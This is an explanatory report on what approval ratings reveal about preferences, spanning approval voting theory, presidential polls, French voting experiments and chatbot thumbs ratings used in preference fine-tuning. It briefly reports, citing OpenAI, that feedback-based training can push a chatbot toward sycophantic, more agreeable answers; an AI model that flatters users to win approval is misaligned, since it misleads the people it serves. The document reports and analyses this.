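# How reliably approve-or-reject ratings show what people want

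## What a yes or a no can tell us

An approval rating records whether a person approves or rejects a single option. Voters rate candidates this way, survey respondents rate presidents, and users of websites and chatbots rate what appears on the screen. A rating takes a second or two to give and is easy to count. But the people who count ratings mostly want to learn what the raters want, which they have to infer from the ratings. Researchers in social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting), survey research and, more recently, the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have examined when this inference holds.

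### One question in four settings

On an approval ballot, each voter marks as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Voters in effect decide separately whether each candidate would be acceptable. An honest voter prefers every marked candidate to every unmarked one, but the ballot doesn't show how the voter would rank the candidates within either group.

Pollsters ask the public much the same question about leaders. George Gallup, a pioneer of American polling, began experimenting with it in the 1930s, and by the start of Harry Truman's presidency his firm had settled on asking whether people approve or disapprove of the way the president is handling the job. Newport and Saad, in *Measuring Presidential Job Approval for 75 Years*, suggest that Gallup wanted to measure opinion between elections, and that a plain approve-or-disapprove question suited him because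 voters on Election Day also have to reduce their feelings to a simple choice. Marquette Law School's *Highest highs and lowest lows* counts 2,846 Gallup approval polls between August 1937 and December 2025. The firm then dropped the question, according to Axios' *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026), but others still ask it. Pew Research Center's *Trump’s Approval Rating Drops* (2026) put approval of Donald Trump at 30% and disapproval at 68% in October 2026.

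The same two percentages can result from very different distributions of feeling. Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026) found 31% approving and 66% disapproving a month later. Only 13% of respondents approved strongly, fewer than half of the approvers, while 54% disapproved strongly, about four in five of the disapprovers.

Social platforms often let people answer only yes, by pressing "like". A missing like doesn't necessarily mean no, because the person may have disliked the post, scrolled past it or never seen it. Chatbots usually offer both a thumbs up and a thumbs down beneath each answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback, lists these thumbs ratings among the most common ways to collect feedback on models in everyday use.

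Developers use such ratings for preference fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) to produce more of what people rate well. They first collect human ratings of answers and train a separate reward model to predict how a person would rate an answer. The language model (called the policy in this setting) then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most developers train on comparisons between two answers, but *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes methods that learn from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT used such ratings as an additional reward signal. Because the ratings shape the model's behavior,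 a developer who misreads them builds the mistake into the product.

### Preference, utility and approval

In philosophy and economics, a preference is a comparison between things, as when a person prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts this with words like "good", which apply to a single item, as an approval does. The encyclopedia gives two classic ways of defining "good" in terms of preferences: a thing is good if it is better than its absence, or if it is better than something neutral. Both need a zero point, and a person who answers yes or no has to supply one. They may mean "better than nothing", "as good as I expected" or "better than the last one", and we can't tell which from the answer.

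Utility represents a person's preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for the options they prefer. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and any rescaling that keeps the order works equally well. Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the size of the gaps, so we can ask whether someone prefers A to B by more than they prefer C to D. Neither kind has to involve pleasure. In this report, a person's "liking" for an option means its utility to them.

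The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone. On that view, there would be little to infer from a yes, since the choice would already be the preference. *Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 1990) shows the problem with this view through the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His choice reveals that he would rather riot than not, but it doesn't reveal whether he wants a change of government, because he may only think it dangerous not to join. Kuran therefore separates the private preference, which a person would express if nobody could connect the answer with them, from the public preference, which they express when others can see it. When social pressure makes the two differ, Kuran calls the result preference falsification, a term quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*.

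### A model of the answer

These ideas fit into one inequality. A person says yes when

*L* + *S* + *e* > *T*

*L* is how much the person likes the option. *S* is the social payoff of saying yes, which is what the person expects to gain or avoid in other people's eyes by approving instead of rejecting. It is zero when nobody can trace the answer and negative when approving would be embarrassing. The term *e* is noise, such as a passing mood, a misread question or a slip of the finger. *T* is the approval threshold, the level of liking above which this person says yes when *S* and *e* are zero.

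Suppose liking runs from 0 to 10 and a worker's threshold for voting yes is 5. Her liking for a new office policy is 4, so she votes no in an anonymous poll. In a show of hands before the manager who wrote the policy, the social benefit of approving adds 2, bringing her total to 6, and she votes yes. A colleague whose liking really is 6 also votes yes.

The parts of the model come from different literatures. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) gives every item a score and every user a hidden threshold, so that lenient users approve nearly everything and strict users approve almost nothing. The noise term appears in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026), which treats feedback as a hidden utility plus a random disturbance, passed through a filter that produces the observed signal. The social payoff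 motivates the rioter in Kuran's account.

A yes shows only that the left side was larger. Adding one point to *S* has the same effect as taking one point off *T*, so we cannot tell from the answer alone whether a person was under pressure or easily satisfied. The highest rating Gallup ever recorded, 90% for George W. Bush after the attacks of September 11, 2001, could have come from greater liking, a lower bar for a president in a crisis, or reluctance to criticise him to an interviewer. Keeping the terms separate is still useful because they have different remedies. Anonymity removes the social pressure but does not make a lenient rater stricter. A larger sample removes much of the noise, because mistaken yeses and noes tend to offset each other, but it does not reduce a pressure that pushes everyone the same way.

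The format of a question can shift a person's threshold for approving. Rasmussen Reports' *Polling Methodology* describes a one-night test in which the firm compared a plain approve-or-disapprove question with one that offered "somewhat" and "strongly". Approval was about 3 to 4 points higher with the graded version, presumably because some people who would not say "approve" were willing to say "somewhat approve".

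### Five ways to misread it

The threshold discards information even when everyone is honest, because an option just above it and an option far above it get the same yes. Raters have different thresholds, so a strict rater may separate two items that a lenient one lumps together, but recovering a full ranking this way takes many raters. Villemaud and colleagues proved that the number of users needed for a near-perfect ranking of *n* items from yes-or-no ratings grows with *n* squared, whereas direct comparisons would require roughly *n* log *n* of them. For 100 items, leaving constant factors aside, that is 10,000 users against about 660 comparisons, even though their model assumes that all users agree on the true order and make no mistakes. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) measures the loss in an election as the ratio of the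 best possible total utility to the total utility of the chosen outcome. When all voters share one threshold and there is a single winner, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of candidates for any rule that does not use chance.

When approvals decide an outcome, a voter may move the threshold on purpose to influence it. *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers* (2024) gives the usual advice, which is to approve every candidate you like better than the winner you expect. A voter who rates a candidate at 6 should therefore withhold approval if the likely winner is an 8 and grant it if the likely winner is a 2, even though the voter likes the candidate equally in both cases.

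Social pressure affects *S* instead. The rater has a clear opinion and isn't trying to influence the result, but approves because others would notice a refusal. Social pressure can also lead people to reject in company what they would accept alone.

For some people, *L* has no settled value. Someone choosing among five objects who knows which one is best doesn't need to rank the other four, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and may never have done so. If asked about one of those four, that person will probably answer anyway. Survey researchers call an answer from someone without an opinion a non-attitude. Tables of presidential approval such as the American Presidency Project's *Presidential Job Approval* have a column for people who don't know, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has no such option. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that raters' preferences drift while they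 work and depend on how someone frames the question. Liking can also rest on a mistake. A user who approves a fluent but false answer does like it, but would stop on learning the facts.

The remaining source of error, which the inequality does not cover, is who responds. In Pew's October survey, 67% of Trump's 2024 voters approved of him, compared with 24% of those who had not voted and 1% of Kamala Harris's voters, so the overall figure for these groups could fall anywhere from 1% to 67% depending on the mix of respondents. Pollsters work hard to control that mix, but on a platform the raters select themselves. Suppose half the users of a chatbot are pleased with an answer, and that 2% of the pleased and 6% of the displeased rate it. Three quarters of the ratings will then be thumbs down, even though every rating is sincere. Timing also affects which replies get rated. *CharacterFlywheel*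 (2026), a report on chatbots in production, found that users often leave an early clarifying question unrated and rate the final answer instead.

### The answer as evidence

We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a rating should change our minds. We start with the odds that the person wants the option and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a wanted option gets this response as an unwanted one.

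Take a chatbot whose users truly want 60% of its answers, in the sense that, well informed and unobserved, they would rather have the answer than not. With no pressure on them, they give a yes to 90% of the wanted answers and to 30% of the unwanted ones. Now let something push them to approve, so that the rates rise to 99% and 80%. For 1,000 rated answers, 600 wanted and 400 unwanted, the counts are:

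| | Yes, wanted | Yes, unwanted | No, wanted | No, unwanted | Chance that a yes means "wanted" | Chance that a no means "unwanted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 540 | 120 | 60 | 280 | 82% | 82% |
| Pressure to approve | 594 | 320 | 6 | 80 | 65% | 93% |

Without pressure, a yes is three times as common for wanted answers as for unwanted ones, so it raises the probability that an answer was wanted from 60% to 82%. Under pressure, a yes is 1.24 times as common for wanted answers and raises that probability only to 65%. A no becomes more informative under pressure, going from seven times as common for unwanted answers to twenty times, because hardly anyone who wanted the answer still rejects it, and those who do reject an answer have overcome the pressure.

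A no is more reliable in the second case, but there are only 86 noes, down from 340, so they don't make up for the less reliable yeses. Someone who took every rating at face value would judge 820 answers correctly in the first case and 674 in the second. Someone who ignored the ratings and assumed that users wanted every answer would judge 600 correctly.

Pressure makes a no a better sign that an answer was unwanted only if it removes a larger share of the noes on wanted answers than of the noes on unwanted ones. In the table, it cuts the first from 60 to 6 and the second from 280 to 80. Suppose instead that users reject one wanted answer in twenty by accident, whatever the pressure. The yes rate on wanted answers then cannot rise above 95%, there are 30 mistaken noes beside the 80 genuine ones, and the chance that a no means "unwanted" drops to 73%, lower than it was without pressure. OpenAI's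 experience looks more like the table. The company wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", while user feedback as a whole can favour more agreeable answers.

All of these calculations need the two yes rates, which a tally of ratings does not supply. Suppose 84% of a chatbot's ratings are thumbs up. Users wanted 90% of the answers if the unpressured rates apply, but only about 21% if the pressured rates do. Finding out which rates apply requires measuring how often people approve answers they do not want, for instance by asking them again where nobody can see the reply.

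## What an honest approval says about preferences

Suppose that all raters know what they like, and nobody feels pressure, makes a slip or votes tactically. Then *S* and *e* are zero in the inequality *L* + *S* + *e* > *T*, and a person says yes exactly when their liking exceeds their threshold. Even in this best case, we usually cannot tell from the answers which option a person likes best, or which of two options most people prefer.

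### Sincere ballots and where to draw the line

*Approval Voting*, by Brams and Fishburn (1978), analyzed elections decided by approval ballots. With four candidates, a voter can fill in the ballot in 16 ways, but only 14 distinguish between candidates, because approving everybody or nobody treats all four the same.

Only a few of the 14 ballots are honest for a given voter. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, call a ballot sincere if it has no "holes", so a voter who approves a candidate also approves everyone they like better. Someone who ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* can sincerely approve *a* alone, *a* and *b*, or *a*, *b* and *c*, but not *a* and *c* without *b*. A sincere ballot therefore splits the voter's ranking into approved candidates above and rejected candidates below, and a strict ranking (one without ties) of *m* candidates can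 be split in *m* − 1 places.

An honest voter's ranking of the options does not determine where to put the cutoff between approval and rejection. This sets approval voting apart from the methods that most voting theory studies. Endriss points out in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classical result on tactical voting, does not immediately apply to approval ballots because it assumes that each ranking has just one sincere vote.

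We can usually recover only part of a voter's ranking from a sincere approval ballot. If we know the ranking is strict and the voter approves *k* of *m* candidates, we can tell which candidate the voter prefers in *k*(*m* − *k*) of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, those with one approved and one rejected candidate. For example, if a voter approves two of four candidates, we learn the preference in four of the six pairs.

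An honest approval ballot reveals a voter's whole preference in one special case, when the preference is dichotomous and the ballot treats equally liked options alike. Brams and Fishburn call preferences dichotomous when a voter sorts the candidates into a better and a worse group and is indifferent among those within each group. For example, a diner with a nut allergy who cares only whether a dish contains nuts has dichotomous preferences over a menu. This diner would approve all the nut-free dishes and no others. (If honest ballots could treat equally liked options differently, the diner could approve one nut-free dish and leave out another without skipping anything better.) But we have to know beforehand that the preference is dichotomous, because a diner with a complete ranking of the menu could hand in the same ballot.

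If all voters have dichotomous preferences, the totals are just as informative about the group. A voter then prefers *x* to *y* only if they approve *x* and reject *y*. Voters who approve both or reject both don't change the gap between the totals, so the gap equals the number of people who prefer *x* minus the number who prefer *y*. The candidate with the most approvals therefore beats or ties every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. A candidate who beats every rival head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner. Brams and Fishburn proved that, among voting systems with a single ballot and no ranking, only approval voting guarantees such a majority choice when preferences are dichotomous. Voters with such preferences also gain nothing by voting tactically, a property called strategyproofness.

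### When the majority prefers the less approved option

The guarantee fails once voters have preferences among the options they approve, or among those they reject. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2014), in *Choosing by Means of Approval-Preferential Voting. The Path-Revised Approval Choice*, imagine a body of 100 members who vote on two proposals, *a* and *b*:

| Voters | Approve | Prefer |
|---|---|---|
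| 25 | only *a* | *a* |
| 35 | both | *b* |
| 40 | neither | *b* |

Proposal *a* receives 60 approvals and *b* receives 35, yet 75 of the 100 members prefer *b*. Only the 25 members whose threshold falls between the two proposals affect the gap between the totals, and all of them prefer *a*. The other 75 either approve both proposals or reject both, so the tally doesn't record that they prefer *b*.

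Camps and colleagues suggest reading an approval as a preference for the proposal over the status quo. On that reading, 60 members prefer *a* to the status quo, 65 prefer the status quo to *b*, and 75 prefer *b* to *a*. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the body chooses, a majority would prefer another.

Even with both approvals and rankings, the winner depends on the rule used to combine them. The rule used in Swiss referendums picks *a*, the only proposal with more approvals than disapprovals. Other rules break the circle by ignoring its smallest majority, the 60 who approve *a*, and so keep the status quo. A third approach picks *b*, the option that most voters place first or second among the three.

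Voters in the Swiss canton of Bern produced a real circle on November 28, 2004. They had before them an amendment from the cantonal parliament and a rival people's amendment, and could say whether they approved each one and which of the two they preferred. Camps and colleagues give the official figures:

| Comparison | Votes for the winner | Votes for the loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's amendment beats the status quo | 109,812 | 102,796 | 7,016 |
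| The status quo beats the people's amendment | 106,832 | 104,144 | 2,688 |
| The people's amendment beats parliament's | 106,863 | 101,586 | 5,277 |

The Swiss rule selects parliament's amendment, although more voters preferred the other one. The votes cast form a circle, but the preferences of everyone who voted may not, because the margins were small and more than 17,000 of the 225,758 voters expressed no preference between the two amendments.

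With three options, the order by number of approvals can be the exact reverse of the majority's order. *Social Choice Rules Driven by Propositional Logic* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2011) gives an example with 26 voters. Nine approve all three options, and five of these rank them *a*, *b*, *c* while four rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. Eight others approve only *b*, and the remaining nine approve only *c*; all 17 rank *a* second. Majorities prefer *a* to *b* (by 14 to 12), and both *a* and *b* to *c* (by 17 to 9). But *c* gets 18 approvals, *b* gets 17 and *a* gets only 9, because the 17 voters who rank *a* second don't approve it.

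### Strength of liking and personal thresholds

An approval also does not show how much a person likes the option. Suppose 100 people rate two options, and each approves anything they like at more than 5 out of 10. Sixty people like option X at 6 and forty like it at 0. Fifty people like option Y at 10 and fifty like it at 4. X wins by 60 approvals to 50, although the average liking is 3.6 for X and 7 for Y. A ranking would not show how much each person likes the options either, but it would show which one they prefer.

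The people in this example share a threshold, but real raters do not. Even if we knew each rater's threshold, we could not compare them directly, because a scale of liking has no natural zero or unit. If we double all of Ann's numbers and add 3, her threshold moves from 5 to 13, but she ranks the options as before, the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same, and she approves the same ones. Saying that Ann is stricter than Ben therefore means nothing until we decide how to line up their scales, and we cannot decide that from their ballots.

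If Ann approves two films out of ten and Ben approves eight, Ben may be easier to please, or he may enjoy films more. The counts alone cannot show which is true, and a statistical model can separate the two explanations only by assuming something about the raters. Villemaud and colleagues could call users lenient or strict because their model gives each item one score for all users, so any remaining difference between users must come from their approval thresholds. Developers who correct for different thresholds when training language models need a similar assumption.

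### The dispute over indeterminacy

Because honest voters can draw the line in different places, the same rankings can lead to different winners. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, built their case against approval voting on this fact. In their main example, six voters rank three candidates A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. A majority of the 15 prefers C to each of the others, and A would lose to either rival head to head. All voters approve their first choice, and each may or may not approve their second. Some of the possible results are:

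| Who also approves a second choice | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Two of the voters who rank C first | 6 | 7 | 4 | B |
| Three of the voters who rank A first | 6 | 5 | 7 | C |
| Everybody | 6 | 9 | 15 | C |

Every ballot in the table is sincere, and each voter's ranking is the same in every row. Yet any of the three candidates can win, depending on where voters draw the line between approving and rejecting. Even A can win, though nine of the 15 voters rank A last. If just two voters also approve the next candidate in their ranking, B wins instead of A.

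Saari and Van Newenhizen write that these 15 voters can produce any outcome, which is slightly too strong. A always gets 6 votes and B gets at least 5, so the order A, C, B cannot occur. Doubling every group makes that order possible, with 12 votes for A, 11 for C and 10 for B.

Their general theorem is that, with three or more candidates, some sets of rankings can produce every possible order of finish, depending on where voters draw the line between approval and rejection. The proof begins with an electorate in which every ranking is equally common. If all these voters draw the line at the same place in their rankings, all the candidates tie. Small changes in where some of them draw it can then turn the tie into any order. The result still holds if the voters' rankings change slightly, and it can occur even when the majority preferences between pairs of candidates are consistent.

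Saari and Van Newenhizen concluded that these properties seem bad enough to disqualify approval voting as a reform. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, always gives the same result for the same rankings. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, C gets 34, B gets 29 and A gets 27.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that the variety of outcomes is a virtue, because voters can draw the line based on how strongly they like the candidates. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, later argued that rankings lack information about acceptability. Two voters can rank the candidates identically even if one finds only the first choice acceptable and the other finds all but the last acceptable. They described rankings and approvals as different kinds of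 information, and we cannot derive either from the other.

Brams and Sanver accept that a candidate who would lose to every rival head to head can win an approval election. But they also proved that, under sincere voting, candidate *i* cannot win if, for some rival *j*, the voters who rank *j* first and *i* last outnumber those who prefer *i* to *j*. Voters who rank *j* first and *i* last always approve *j* and never *i*. In the best case for *i*, everyone who prefers *i* to *j* approves *i* but not *j*, and the remaining voters approve both. Even then, *j* stays ahead because more voters approve *j* but not *i* than approve *i* but not *j*.

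Condorcet himself came to hold a similar view of acceptability. Camps and colleagues quote him as writing in 1789 that it is generally more important to be sure of electing someone worthy of the office than to have a small chance of electing the worthiest. They give an example in which 500,001 voters approve both candidates but prefer *a*, while 500,000 approve only *b*. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must elect *a*, by a majority of one, even though every voter approves *b* and nearly half reject *a*. Most people would probably call *b* the better choice, and the approvals reveal this.

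The two sides agree on the mathematics and disagree about what a voter's line represents. If the two voters who add B to their ballots in the 15-voter example do so because they find B acceptable, the first two rows of the table describe electorates with different opinions, and it makes sense for them to elect different candidates. If the same two voters would have drawn the line elsewhere on another day, or on a differently worded ballot, B wins by accident. The theorem doesn't settle which reading is right, because it covers every place where a voter could draw the line, however unlikely. Saari and Van Newenhizen acknowledge that finding the most likely outcomes would take a probability model. In an earlier version, *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting* (1985), they called the outcomes "stochastic", which suggests that voters choose their line at random, but it would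 take experiments to find out whether they do.

### How voters draw the line in practice

In *Approval Voting*, Laslier and Vander Straeten (2003) report an approval voting experiment they ran during the first round of the French presidential election on April 21, 2002, in the small town of Gy-les-Nonains and at several polling stations in Orsay. A week earlier, they wrote to all of the roughly 5,200 registered voters there to explain approval voting. After casting their official vote, people could go to a second booth and fill in an approval ballot listing the same 16 candidates. Of the 3,246 people who voted, 2,597 (80%) took part. Because the approval ballots didn't count toward the election result, participants had little reason to vote tactically.

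The participants approved an average of 3.15 of the 16 candidates. About 11% of the valid ballots had only one approval, and 71% had two to four. A ballot with three approvals shows which candidate the voter prefers in only 39 of the 120 possible pairs, so even these willing participants left most of their ranking unstated. In contrast, when the Mathematical Association of America elected its president by approval voting in 1987, 79% of voters approved only one of the five candidates. The ballots do not show whether those members had stricter standards, knew only one name or wanted to avoid helping their favorite's rivals.

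In Orsay, 36.2% of participants approved the conservative president Jacques Chirac and 35.2% approved the centrist François Bayrou. In the official vote at the same polling stations, Chirac got 18.8% and Bayrou 10.3%. The two had almost the same approval, but many more voters chose Chirac when they could pick only one candidate.

To measure this difference, Laslier and Vander Straeten estimated a number called a lever for each candidate. In their model, a voter casts the official vote for one of the candidates they approve, with probabilities proportional to the levers. With Chirac's lever set at 1, the estimates were 1.16 for the nationalist Jean-Marie Le Pen, 0.73 for the Socialist Lionel Jospin, 0.49 for Bayrou and 0.08 for Christiane Taubira. A voter who approved only Le Pen and Bayrou would therefore have had about a 70% chance of voting for Le Pen. The levers reflect more than liking,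 because some people cast their official vote for a candidate with a better chance of winning. But they still show that approvals on the same ballot can stand for very different degrees of support.

Le Pen came second in the official vote and went through to the runoff against Chirac. When the researchers extrapolated their approval results to the whole country, he fell to fourth place, with 25.1%, behind Chirac, Jospin and Bayrou. That national estimate is weak because it rests on only two places, and Le Pen's approval was 32.7% in Gy-les-Nonains but only 11.7% in Orsay. *Vote par approbation, vote par note* (2013) reports a similar result from a later experiment, held in three French municipalities in 2012, where approval ballots ranked the candidates differently from the official vote after corrections for who took part.

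Approval ballots record which candidates each voter finds acceptable, so they can also show preferences that a single vote hides. The official results of the 2017 French election suggested that voters were rejecting the existing parties. Baujard, in *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, found no such rejection in the approval ballots, but did find signs that the barriers between political camps, including between traditional and populist parties, were weakening in voters' minds.

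The 2012 experiment offers the most direct evidence on whether voters have a fixed line between approving and rejecting. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2022) reports that 2,340 of the about 5,000 voters invited took part. The experiment tested approval voting and evaluative voting, in which voters grade every candidate and the highest total wins. One evaluative ballot used grades from 0 to 20, another used 0, 1 and 2, and a third used −1, 0 and 1.

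The two three-grade scales, −1 to 1 and 0 to 2, are mathematically the same. Adding 1 to every grade turns the first into the second, and if every voter grades every candidate, this raises all the totals equally and doesn't change the winner. If voters had a fixed idea of which candidates were good, middling and bad, the labels would make no difference.

Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, found that the labels made a difference. Voters' orderings of the candidates did not conflict between scales, but simply shifting or stretching the grades on one scale could not reproduce the results on another. The researchers point in particular to the symbolic power of negative grades. This effect was stronger for some candidates than for others, so changing the labels could change who wins. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable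 grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, confirmed the effect of negative grades with data from the 2017 election.

A likely explanation is that voters treat zero as the grade for having no view. On the scale from −1 to 1, a zero puts an unfamiliar candidate in the middle, but on the scale from 0 to 2 it puts them at the bottom, level with candidates the voter detests. An approval ballot works like the second scale, because a voter leaves the box empty for a candidate they oppose, for one who falls just short of their threshold for approval, and for one they have never heard of.

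## Approvals cast to influence the outcome

A committee member who would be happy with either of two job candidates may approve only her favorite, because approving the other could keep her favorite from getting the job. This is strategic voting, which means choosing a ballot for its effect on the outcome, given how one expects others to vote. She can do this even in a private booth, where the social payoff *S* is zero, by changing her threshold *T*.

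Preference falsification works through *S* instead. The worker who raises her hand for her manager's policy gives in to pressure, and she might raise it even if the policy were certain to pass. A secret ballot removes that pressure but not the reason for strategic voting, because secret votes count as much as public ones.

### Gibbard's theorem and two exceptions

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that strategic voting is possible under any voting procedure that involves no chance, can end in at least three different outcomes, and gives nobody the power to dictate the result. Under such a procedure, some voter will have no ballot that is best whatever the others do, and will have to guess how they will vote. The theorem covers every kind of ballot, including approvals.

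A majority vote between two options escapes the theorem, because voting for the option you prefer can never hurt you. Approval voting escapes it when all voters have dichotomous preferences, since Gibbard assumed that people may have any preferences at all. Brams and Fishburn proved that a voter with only two levels of liking can never do better than to approve every good option and no bad one. To see why, take any other ballot and correct it one mark at a time, holding the other votes fixed and breaking ties by a fair lottery:

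- Adding an approval for a good option changes the result only if that option was tied for the lead or one vote behind. It then wins outright or joins the tie.
- Removing an approval from a bad option changes the result only if that option was in the lead. It then drops out of a tie, or has to share first place with the options one vote behind it.

Neither change can lower the chance that a good option wins, so the fully corrected ballot is at least as good as the original.

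Brams and Fishburn also showed that no other single-ballot system without rankings has this property for every dichotomous preference. When people can vote for only one candidate, for example, a voter who likes two candidates equally has to guess which has the better chance of winning. In *Strongly sincere best responses under approval voting and arbitrary preferences*, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2019) extended the result to voters with a wider range of attitudes to ties.

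### How polls decide the middle option

A voter who ranks the options at more than two levels should still approve all her favorites and none of the options she likes least. Brams and Fishburn proved that any ballot breaking this rule is dominated, meaning that some other ballot is never worse and sometimes better. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C is left with two sincere ballots, A alone or both A and B, and neither is always best.

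Suppose she likes A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. The table gives the result of each ballot for two ways the other voters might have voted, with her liking for the result in brackets:

| Approvals from other voters | She approves A | She approves A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A 48, B 48, C 30 | A wins (10) | A and B tie (8 on average) |
| A 30, B 48, C 48 | B and C tie (3 on average) | B wins (6) |

Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C. If the polls show a close race between A and B, she should withhold her approval from B. If they show a close race between B and C, she should approve B.

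When she is unsure which race will be close, she has to weigh the chances. Approving B could gain her up to 6 points in a close race between B and C, but lose her up to 4 in one between A and B. She should therefore approve B if a close race between B and C is more than two-thirds as likely as one between A and B. Weber, in *Approval Voting*, considers voters who know nothing about the others' intentions and treat all close races as equally likely. They should approve every candidate they rate above their average rating for all the candidates. Here the average is 5.3, so she should approve B. If a candidate she rates at 9 replaced C, the average would rise to 8.3 and she should no longer approve B.

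When voters cast approvals to influence the outcome, an approval can give no information about whether they like an option. Suppose 100 voters all rank the candidates A, B, C, and half of them rate B at 8 while the other half rate B at 2. If they are all sure that only B and C can win, all 100 approve B. If they are all sure that only A and B can win, none of them do. In the first case, voters who like B and voters who don't are equally likely to approve B, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an approval should not change our estimate of whether a voter likes B.

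### The leader rule

Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, showed why the usual tactical advice is sound and extended it to the expected winner. Under the resulting rule, a voter approves every candidate she prefers to the expected winner and rejects every candidate she likes less. She approves the expected winner only if she prefers that candidate to the expected runner-up. *The Leader rule* (Laslier, 2009) gave the rule its name.

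A ballot can change the result only when the leading candidates finish within a vote of each other. Laslier assumed that each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so no result is completely certain. In a very large electorate, three-way ties are then negligibly rare compared with two-way ties, and if a candidate other than the leader ties for first place, the tie is almost certainly with the leader. The voter can therefore decide whether to approve each other candidate by comparing that candidate with the leader, and whether to approve the leader by comparing the leader with the runner-up. She only needs to know which two candidates are ahead, and the resulting ballot is always sincere.

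If everyone follows the rule and the result matches the forecast, the winner is a Condorcet winner. In Saari and Van Newenhizen's example of 15 voters, six rank the candidates A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. Suppose they represent a large electorate in the same proportions, and everyone expects C to win and A to come second. The six then approve only A, the five approve B and C, and the four approve only C. C gets 9 approvals, A gets 6 and B gets 5, as forecast, and C is the Condorcet winner.

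This works in general because the runner-up's approvals come from everyone who prefers the runner-up to the leader, and the leader's come from everyone who prefers the leader to the runner-up. The two totals add up to the whole electorate, so if the leader is ahead, a majority prefers the leader to the runner-up. Every other candidate has fewer approvals than the runner-up, so fewer than half the voters prefer that candidate to the leader.

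The result holds only if the votes match the forecast that voters were responding to. If the majority preferences form a cycle, no forecast without ties can match the votes it produces. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, voters who keep adjusting to new polls may never stop changing their votes. Laslier cites an example from a later book by Brams and Fishburn in which continual polling makes the same sequence of outcomes repeat.

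The leader rule also weakens Brams, Fishburn and Merrill's defense of approval voting, which relied on voters deciding whom to approve by how strongly they like each candidate. A voter who follows the rule uses only the order of her preferences. In the example, C's 9 approvals come from the voters who prefer C to A, and do not show whether any of them finds C acceptable.

### When it pays to skip a better candidate

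Every tactical ballot described so far has been sincere. When a voter has three levels of preference, tactical ballots are always sincere, because she only has to decide whether to approve the middle group. Brams and Fishburn found that when she has four levels, her best ballot can be an insincere one that approves her first and third choices but not her second.

In their example she prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *d*. All other voters belong to two camps, one of which approves *a* and *b* and the other *c* and *d*. She expects one camp to be larger by at least two votes but doesn't know which:

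| Her ballot | If the *a*–*b* camp is larger | If the *c*–*d* camp is larger |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* wins | *c* and *d* tie |
| *a*, *b* | *a* and *b* tie | *c* and *d* tie |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* and *b* tie | *c* wins |
| *a*, *c* | *a* wins | *c* wins |

Only the insincere ballot gives the voter the better candidate from whichever camp wins. Laslier's model excludes this case because it assumes a forecast without ties, and here *a* and *b* always have equal support from other voters.

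If she knew which camp was larger, a sincere ballot would serve her just as well. Endriss, in *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting*, asked when this holds for any voter who knows all the other ballots. The difficulty lies in ties, since a voter may have to choose between one tied group and another. Endriss proved that she always has a sincere ballot among her best ones if her preferences over tied groups meet three conditions:

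- A tie is never better for her than its best member winning alone, and never worse than its worst member winning alone.
- If she prefers *b* to *a* and *a* is in the tie, then swapping *a* for *b*, adding *b* or removing *a* leaves the tie at least as good. Only one of the three has to do so.
- Removing a candidate she likes less than the tie as a whole doesn't make the tie worse.

These conditions hold if a fair lottery breaks ties and the voter cares about how much she likes the winner on average. They also hold for optimists, who judge a tie by its best member, and for pessimists, who judge it by its worst.

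Endriss gives an example with four candidates in which insincerity may pay if the third condition fails. The voter's first to fourth choices have 9, 10, 9 and 10 approvals from the others. Suppose she likes them at 10, 6, 5 and 0. The last column of the table assumes that, instead of a lottery, a chairperson breaks ties. The chairperson's own ranking is equally likely to be first, third, fourth, second or third, fourth, first, second, where the words stand for the voter's choices:

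| Her ballot | Result | Average liking with a lottery | Average liking with the chairperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | First, second and fourth tie | 5.3 | 5 |
| First and second | Second wins | 6 | 6 |
| First and third | All four tie | 5.25 | 7.5 |

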